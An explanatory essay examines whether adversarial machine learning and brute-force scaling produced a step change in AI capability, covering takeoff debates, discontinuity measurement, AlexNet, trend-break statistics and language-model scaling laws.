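# Whether Adversarial Machine Learning and Brute-Force Scaling Are a Step Change in What AI Can Do

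## What the claim says and the methods it is about

A step change in artificial intelligence (AI) is a departure from the earlier trend in what AI systems can do. Some researchers and commentators credit two kinds of method with producing one. Adversarial machine learning uses one process to work against a model, either to train the model or to make it fail. Brute-force scaling raises capability mainly by adding parameters, data and compute, while the method stays largely the same. Others see the same history as many small gains adding up.

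Part of the disagreement is about words. "Adversarial" covers several quite different practices, "brute force" began as an insult, and "step change" has at least three meanings, so the claim can be true in any one sense and false in the others.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes it as connected layers of simple units, with input units at one end, output units at the other, and hidden layers in the middle. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the network's parameters. Before training, both the parameters and the output are more or less random.

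Training corrects them a little at a time. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and the gradient tells, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − (step size × gradient)

A toy network with a single parameter w multiplies its input by w. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6, so w should be 3. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The gradient is −16, so with a step size of 0.1, w moves to 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. One more step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. A real network does this with millions or billions of parameters at once. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates all the gradients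 by starting from the error at the output and going backwards through the layers.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In an ordinary network every training example passes through every parameter, so compute grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. The image-labelling network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012, which set off the current wave of interest, had 60 million parameters and learned from roughly a million pictures. A language model learns from text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the text itself supplies the right answer.

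Reinforcement learning trains a system without showing it the right answers. The system tries an action, receives a reward or doesn't, and adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The method first became famous through games, and developers now also use it to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

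### Three practices called "adversarial"

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator network produces fakes, such as photographs of people who don't exist, while a second network learns to distinguish the fakes from real data. Each network improves by training against the other.

Self-play means training a system on games or tasks against copies of itself. The opponent improves as the system does, so there is always something to learn from, and nobody has to supply a stronger teacher.

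An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Marcus lists some early cases: lightly defaced stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle that was misclassified as a rifle. In adversarial training, the usual remedy, developers create such inputs to fool their own model, then train it on them with the correct labels to make it more resistant to such attacks.

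People use GANs and self-play to make AI systems more capable. Adversarial examples expose a weakness in a system, and people use adversarial training to try to repair it. A vision system that no longer mistakes a turtle for a rifle is harder to fool, but it can't recognise anything it couldn't recognise before. So if someone cites self-play in board games as proof that "adversarial machine learning" transformed AI, their evidence doesn't cover hardened image classifiers. Nor is the failure of a defence evidence against self-play.

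### Brute force, from chess to language models

The term "brute force" came into the argument through chess. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, recalls that the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching deeply through enormous numbers of possible continuations. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, twenty years later, and in speech recognition in the 1970s, where statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

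Sutton's explanation is largely economic. The cost of computation falls exponentially. A researcher who treats today's compute as fixed can only improve a system by adding human knowledge, which helps for a while. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

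In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton counts self-play as a form of learning, and so as a way to use massive computation. This makes it hard to separate the contributions of adversarial methods and scaling. If a self-play system improves sharply, the improvement alone doesn't show whether it came from the opponent or the compute. The essay is also weaker support for a step change than its reputation suggests. Sutton mentions breakthroughs, but he argues that general methods win in the long run because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially.

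In the same years, "brute force" was still a criticism. Marcus granted that the approach had worked well for ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that the 2012 network won, because every picture there falls into one of a limited set of categories. But he denied that it was a general solution to AI, because he distinguished interpolation, answering new cases that lie among the training examples, from extrapolation, going beyond them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. Marcus reports that adding hidden units or layers didn't help.

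Leonid Bershidsky made the claim more bluntly in *Why artificial intelligence is no game changer*, a Bloomberg column that TechCentral carried in December 2017. He wrote that AI relied on the brute force of computers and whatever training data they could get. He knew that error rates in labelling images had fallen from 28.5% in 2010 to under 2.5%. But he considered the advance from computers beating people at Othello in 1980 to beating them at poker in 2017 "a quantitative leap rather than a qualitative one".

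These documents reflect the state of AI when they were written. Marcus thought deep learning had little hope of answering questions such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions. His worry about extrapolation is harder to rule out, because far fewer questions fall outside the training data of a model trained on most of the internet. Marcus remains a critic, and in 2026 he still disputed that the newest models amount to general intelligence.

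In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that the industry cites his essay *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models. Sutton agreed that these models are a way of using massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written, and the supply of that runs out. He expects systems that learn from their own experience (act, see what happens, adjust) to overtake them. Language models would then be another case of the pattern the essay describes, in which methods built on human knowledge are overtaken. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton thought this possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice.

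### Three readings of "step change"

A savings account shows the difference. Someone puts away 200 a month, and the balance climbs in a straight line.

Suppose someone who saves 200 a month inherits 5,000. Her balance rises above its earlier trend line, then keeps growing by 200 a month. This is a level jump, a one-off rise above the value that the earlier trend predicted.

Suppose instead that she gets a better job and saves 400 a month. Her savings don't jump on the day she starts, but after a year she has 2,400 more than she would have had on the old trend, and the gap keeps widening. This is a rate change, a lasting change in the slope of the trend.

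A threshold crossing happens when a gradual gain passes a certain point and makes something newly practical. For example, a woman who hasn't changed how she saves may one month reach the 20,000 she needs for a deposit on a flat. Her life is about to change a great deal, even though her balance grew by the usual amount that month.

If capability follows the trend a + bt, where t is time, a level jump increases a and a rate change alters b. A threshold crossing can happen without either, because it depends on what a given level of capability makes possible. Much of the disagreement over AI progress seems to arise because some people describe what AI can now be used for while others describe the trend in its measured capability.

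### Sudden, or merely fast

The best-known argument over jumps in AI is the long written exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021). Both work on the risks of advanced AI and neither expects slow progress, but they disagree about what happens on the way to very powerful systems.

Christiano expects continuous progress. In an earlier essay, he proposed a test of this view, predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. His best argument is that developers are trying to make AI useful, with a lot of money and many competitors, so any improvement that makes it much more useful will appear early in a crude form and then get better. He expects poor coding assistants, then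 better ones, and at some point AI that doubles the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Progress would then be extremely fast, but each stage would give warning of the next.

Yudkowsky disputes the inference that a slightly worse precursor will have only slightly less impact. A precursor can contain 19 of the 20 key ideas and have far less than 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. His clearest example is the nuclear pile. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the one before. After 10,000 generations, a multiple of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about one 22,000th of its starting size, while a multiple of 1.001 makes it grow about 22,000-fold. The physics is continuous, but a 0.2% change in the multiple makes the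 difference between a reaction that dies out and one that runs away. He expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build power stations, so the sudden jump in those abilities from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about a technology whose makers are aiming directly at usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that the example still proves that a small design change can bring many abilities at once. Both points seem right. The example shows that such a jump can happen, but not how likely one is when thousands of engineers are working on every part of the problem.

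Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend with very little new technology. In a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump, and asked him what he expected a graph of chess-engine quality over time to look like. More broadly, Christiano thought a newcomer with a big budget can leap ahead on problems that have had little funding. If so, surprises should become rarer as more people and money enter AI.

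"Slow takeoff", the usual name for Christiano's view, is misleading, because continuous growth can still be fast. The post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a numerical example. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human work, that AI output triples every year, and that human output stays flat. The whole economy then grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in four successive years, and doubles in the fifth, when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as much. Someone watching only the total would think the underlying trend had changed, even though it hadn't.

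The two men did agree on one bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A later comment under the post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

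Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but the result does little to settle whether AI progress comes in jumps. Christiano had said beforehand that losing the bet would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%. In the same post he warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had done.

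### What would count as evidence

Evidence for a level jump would be a new system that scores well above the value predicted from its predecessors, on a measure chosen before the result was known, with later systems improving from that higher level at roughly the old pace. Evidence against a jump would be that the high score lies within the usual scatter, or that a smaller system built in the same way had already achieved most of the gain.

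Establishing a change in the rate of progress requires a series of systems whose results improve faster than before on more than one measure, and continue to do so. One system is not enough, and a temporary speedup followed by a return to the earlier rate counts against the claim.

When AI systems cross a threshold, people start handing over work they used to do themselves, even though the systems' measured ability is rising only slowly. If scores rise sharply but nobody works differently, there is no sign that the systems have crossed a threshold.

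Even a clear break in the trend would not show what caused it. Researchers can credit an adversarial method only if they compare it with training that uses the same compute and no opponent. Crediting scale requires keeping the method fixed and changing only the size.

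## How to measure whether progress jumped

To test for a level jump, researchers must decide what to measure, how to project the past trend forward, and how far a result must exceed that projection to count as a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, devised a simple way to do this for any technology and applied it to ships, bridges, bombs and computers.

### Counting the surprise in years

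In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher starts by picking a metric with a historical record, such as the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day. She works out the average rate of progress before the new data point, over whatever stretch of the record she thinks is relevant. Then she calculates how many years of progress at that rate the new point represents, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

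excess = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new invention reaches 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the excess is 95 years. For exponential growth, the same calculation uses the logarithm of each value. Because the formula subtracts elapsed time, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once doesn't count as a jump.

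AI Impacts treats ten years of excess progress as substantial and a hundred as large. It requires at least two earlier data points and excludes firsts. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which would be infinitely many years of progress.

The method's main weakness is that the choice of trend can change the result enormously. Researchers at AI Impacts assume a straight line or an exponential unless the record is very clearly something else, and they don't search for better-fitting curves. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, it was around 400 years ahead. But Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous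 progress in history* that the navy's ships followed a trend closer to a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening towards a vertical line. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead.

AI Impacts' researchers call a jump "robust" if they judge that it departs clearly from a well-established trend. If progress stays fast after a jump, they usually start a new trend at the third point. They therefore count a change in the rate of progress as one or two jumps, then treat the faster rate as the new trend. This makes the method better suited to finding jumps in level than changes in rate.

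### What the survey of 37 trends found

Grace reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five that brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were so unclear that the departures weren't very surprising. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

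Some of the ten fit more than one reading of "step change". In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance by 140 years' worth of earlier progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and afterwards rose by 5.7 degrees a year, so this was both a level jump and a rate change. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't enter the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were far ahead of ships, so a threshold crossing in range caused a level jump in transatlantic speed. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane would have been only about six years ahead of the ship trend if it had been able to fly that far.

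AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which counts 38 trends rather than 37, found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends. Each trend had an average of 0.001 such jumps a year, and they made up about 1.4% of new data points.

These figures are at best a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump, and none of them is the probability that AI will. AI Impacts found its candidates by asking for suggestions of discontinuous technologies, offering a bounty for them and searching for images of abrupt graphs. The 32% also depends on how far back the records go, which for tall buildings is thousands of years. The survey does show that large jumps happen, and that they are uncommon even among trends chosen because they looked abrupt. AI Impacts considers the base rate very low and finds the arguments for expecting a higher one in AI unconvincing, though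 it calls the question open.

Another reason for caution in applying the ten-year bar to AI is that it can miss large jumps in fast-moving fields. If performance doubles every fifty years, a result ten years ahead of the trend is only about 15% better than expected. In a field where it doubles every year, being five years ahead means performing 32 times better than expected, yet this falls short of the bar. Computer chess, for instance, had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, but an advance in 2007 was worth a little over five.

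### AlexNet, worked through

AlexNet, the 2012 image-labelling network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, is the obvious test case. The ImageNet contest scored programs by their top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label was not among a program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won.

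On a linear scale, the winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. Since 9.4 / 2.4 is about 3.9, AlexNet made about 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, an excess of 2.9 years. But a linear scale counts a drop from 2% to 1% the same as a drop from 50% to 49%, and the first is probably much harder. Two other scales account for this.

| Scale | Change, 2010–11 | Change, 2011–12 | Years of earlier progress | Excess in years |
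|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same answers, rounded to three, four and six years, and concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years.

That verdict is shaky, because the trend has only two points. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.2%, just 1.4 points worse, the excess would have been about 10 years on the linear scale and 13 on the logarithmic one. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

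Comparing entries within the 2012 contest avoids the problem. The second-best team had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. So the older methods had stopped improving on this measure, and AlexNet beat them all by nearly ten percentage points. A year later, nine teams had lower error rates than AlexNet's, and the vast majority of entries used the same general kind of network.

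Later results make 2012 look more like a change in the rate of progress. The winning error was 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015. Proportionally, the error fell by about 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three years. In percentage points, though, it fell sharply once, by 9.4 in 2012, and then by only 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1. Some of the faster progress may also have come from the additional teams that AlexNet attracted. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

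### No good y-axis

A test score can appear to jump even when the ability it measures is rising steadily. Suppose a system's ability rises by one unit a year, from −4 to 2, and its score is the logistic function of its ability, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. Its scores are then 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Someone who had seen only the first three scores and extended the average gain would expect about 17% the next year, but the score would be 27%. Later, as the curve flattened out near 100%, people would think progress had stalled.

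Capability can't be observed directly, so people have to infer it from scores. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that capability has no known interval scale, meaning a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Inferring capability from a score relies on two links. The score has to reflect what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at maths. If both links hold roughly, the higher scorer is probably better at maths, but we can only say how much better if both links are almost exact. For example, scoring 6 out of 10 when someone else scores 4 doesn't make a person 50% better at maths.

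The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a 50% success rate task for the model would take a skilled human. Lewis shows that taking this measure literally gives strange results. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

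Even if the argument holds, people can still say that one model is better than another, and usually which of two very unequal gaps is larger. They can also make concrete forecasts, since a model either solves a particular problem by a particular date or doesn't. They can identify a threshold crossing without units, provided somebody defines the threshold by what people can do with the system. Lewis thinks economic measures such as revenue or unemployment are the least bad summary, because people care about those numbers directly. One commenter under his post replies that scientists and engineers have long coped with imperfect measures by building models that predict the outcome they need and constantly checking those models.

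Lewis's argument also allows for real breaks. Stretching an axis smoothly can bend a straight line, but it can't put a gap or a sharp corner into a smooth curve. If anyone could measure capability continuously, a real break would appear however smoothly the axis was stretched. In practice, people have data from a few dozen models, with some scatter, and a sharp corner often fits those points about as well as a gentle bend.

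### Combining many benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is only informative for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. To get a long record, researchers combine many benchmarks using a model from educational testing called item response theory. Its two-parameter version is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that a test-taker gets an item right, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and σ is the logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability is one unit above difficulty, P is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

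Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a single item, with the model's average score on the benchmark in place of P. They use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the scores together. This way, they can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, through other models that share benchmarks with both. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one overall score.

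The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every discrimination. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. This choice doesn't affect whether the pace of progress appears to change, because if the pace doubles on one scale, it doubles on any other that differs only in its zero and unit size.

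The S-curve determines which score differences count as equal steps in ability. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either. Lewis grants that this choice mostly affects fine detail. He worries more that developers keep replacing the tests. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than the formula allows for, steady progress will look faster once they come into use. He finds that benchmarks released from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, and suggests that this could account for an apparent speed-up in 2024. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since it is also consistent with a real speed-up.

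### Looking for a break in the line

Given a series of scores, a standard way to look for a step change is breakpoint regression. The analyst fits a line that may change at some date c:

y = α + βt + δD + γ(t − c)D

Here y is the score, t is time, and D is 0 before the date c and 1 from then on. The earlier trend starts at α and rises by β per unit of time. δ is the jump in level, and γ is the change in rate. For the saver who gets a better job, β is 200 a month and γ is another 200. For the saver who inherits, δ is 5,000. The slope ratio, (β + γ) / β, is the new pace divided by the old. Anthropic used a ratio of this kind to assess its model Claude Mythos Preview.

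A line that may bend always fits at least as well as one that can't, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. The Chow test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. With S₁ for the total squared error around one straight line, S₂ for the total around two separate lines, and n for the number of data points:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

A large F is evidence of a break, but how large it must be depends on how the analyst chose the date. If she tries ten dates and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%, though it's lower in practice because neighbouring dates give similar results. A bootstrap test corrects for this search. The analyst simulates many records that have no break, searches each one in the same way, and counts how often the largest F is at least as large as the one from the real record.

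*TasteVal* (2026), a study that compares AI systems' research judgement with that of human experts, looked for a change of trend at every release date that left at least three models on each side. It reports a change in December 2025 for one measure, the compute multiplier. For another, the performance multiplier, the best-fitting date was also in December 2025, with an F of 7.2. With a dozen models and a date fixed in advance, that would easily pass the usual 5% test. After correcting for the search over dates, however, the researchers found that chance would produce an F that large about 12% of the time, and they kept a single trend line for this measure.

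Another safeguard is to penalize complexity. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) score a trend line by how closely it fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. A break in the trend might add two parameters, its date and the change in slope. With data from 12 AI models, adding the break improves the score only if it cuts the squared error by at least 28% under AIC, or 34% under BIC. With 100 models, 4% or 9% is enough. Most claims about a recent break rest on very few models after it, and when there are only three, a single unusual model can largely determine the new slope.

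The safest check is to predict results that nobody has seen yet. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares three kinds of curve on METR's time-horizon data and finds that an S-shaped one fits by far the best, which would mean that progress levels off unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning models comes along. But it measures the fit on the same small set of models used to draw the curves. The lower half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the real test is how well each curve predicts later models. Ho and colleagues did test a forecast, projecting the trend forward from September 2024, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. However, they chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear.

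The timing of releases can also create a break. If companies cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from nine months to three over the course of a year, that year's releases will show 18 months of progress, even though research has gone no faster. Releasing more models can make progress look faster too, because analysts often follow only the best score so far, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Among equally good models, the highest of two scores will be on average 0.56 standard deviations of the noise above the models' true level, and the highest of ten will be 1.54 above it.

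An analyst can also miss a real speed-up. Suppose progress speeds up by 20% every year and the alarm is set at a doubling of the pace. An analyst who always compares this year with last year will get a ratio of 1.2 every time and never raise the alarm, even though the pace more than doubles in four years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety rules, recommends measuring the earlier trend over a fixed period.

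### How soon a speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, so they knew the right answer. In a typical run, they created 600 models over ten years, with abilities that rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the original pace. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers then estimated abilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one break to the leading models, estimating the date of the break from the data too. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it passed a set threshold.

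With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. Speed-ups of four or eight times were barely easier to detect. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

They also ran the method on data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Epoch AI's summary for general readers includes the two to three months but not the false alarms. On the real record, the method gives a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2.

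The false alarms make an alarm much weaker evidence of a real speed-up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has really doubled, and that the method never misses a real doubling. With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The simulated speed-ups also begin on a single day, which makes them easier to detect than gradual ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real speed-up might build up gradually, which would call for other methods.

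## Scaling laws and how much progress comes from compute

Researchers can find out how much of AI's progress comes from size alone by training models of many sizes with the same method and comparing the results. A scaling law is the formula they fit to those results. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, amount of training data and compute.

### Two sets of training runs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most were transformers, a network design from 2017 that can draw directly on every earlier token in a passage when it predicts the next one. They then measured each model's loss on text it hadn't been trained on. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of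 the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

As long as neither parameters nor data ran short, the loss followed a power law:

loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.05

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them breaking down at the upper end. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss when the number of parameters was fixed.

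"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as big but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers put most of their extra compute into size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice with more than 400 transformers of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, tried many sizes at each, and found that an intermediate size had the lowest loss. Their third method was to fit a single formula to all the final losses. By all three methods, parameters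 and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they shrank the training step size on the same schedule in every run, regardless of its length, which made training on less data look less effective than it is.

To test their answer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The best-known result in the study of scaling is therefore partly about method, because the improvement came from using the same amount of compute differently.

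### The formula, worked through

The fitted formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

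Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data cost a hundred times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

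The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12, and the second by only 0.06. The probability the model typically gives the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3% and then to 17.3%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18.5%. The last row is far outside the range of the experiments, so it is an illustration of the formula, not a forecast for a real model.

The constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a chart in the original paper, then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Their paper also rounded the data exponent too coarsely. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the same hundredfold increase lowers the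 loss by about 0.09, from 1.97 to 1.89.

The correction strengthens the case for balanced growth. At Chinchilla's scale, the old constants implied that developers should train on around 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

### Smooth gains, unless spending jumps

With either set of constants, the loss falls smoothly as N and D grow, and each hundredfold increase in compute reduces it by less than the one before. The loss would drop suddenly only if developers sharply increased compute or changed the method.

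Past growth in training compute gives an idea of how large a jump in spending would have to be to count as a step change. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since deep learning began. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years, so a developer who put a hundred times the usual compute into one model would get 3.3 years of progress at once. That is a jump in level, but well short of AI Impacts' ten-year bar, which would take about a million times the usual compute to reach by spending alone. A step due to brute force would most likely be around 2018 and 2019, when Ho and colleagues describe a sharp rise in training compute before growth returned to its earlier rate.

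Scaling laws have two important limits. The first is that loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it does the tasks people pay for. Loss is averaged over every token, including many easy ones that don't affect whether an answer is right, so a small drop could make little or much difference in practice. Some test scores have risen sharply while loss fell smoothly.

The other limit is that a scaling law describes only one method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local empirical models because their slopes differ between experimental settings. A developer who changes the architecture, the data or the training recipe may end up on a different curve, so a smooth curve for the old method doesn't rule out a jump in performance with the new one.

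### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Developers have changed their methods many times since 2012. To estimate what those changes were worth, Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text. They started from the Hoffmann formula but let parameters and data become more valuable over time:

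effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))
effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of algorithmic progress. A regression finds the values that best reproduce all the losses. According to this analysis, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute, and actual compute grew about a millionfold. Because these factors multiply, their shares must be calculated on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for about 58% of the total.

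Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models directly, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling. They estimated that the transformer improved performance as much as would a 7.2-fold increase in compute (range 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

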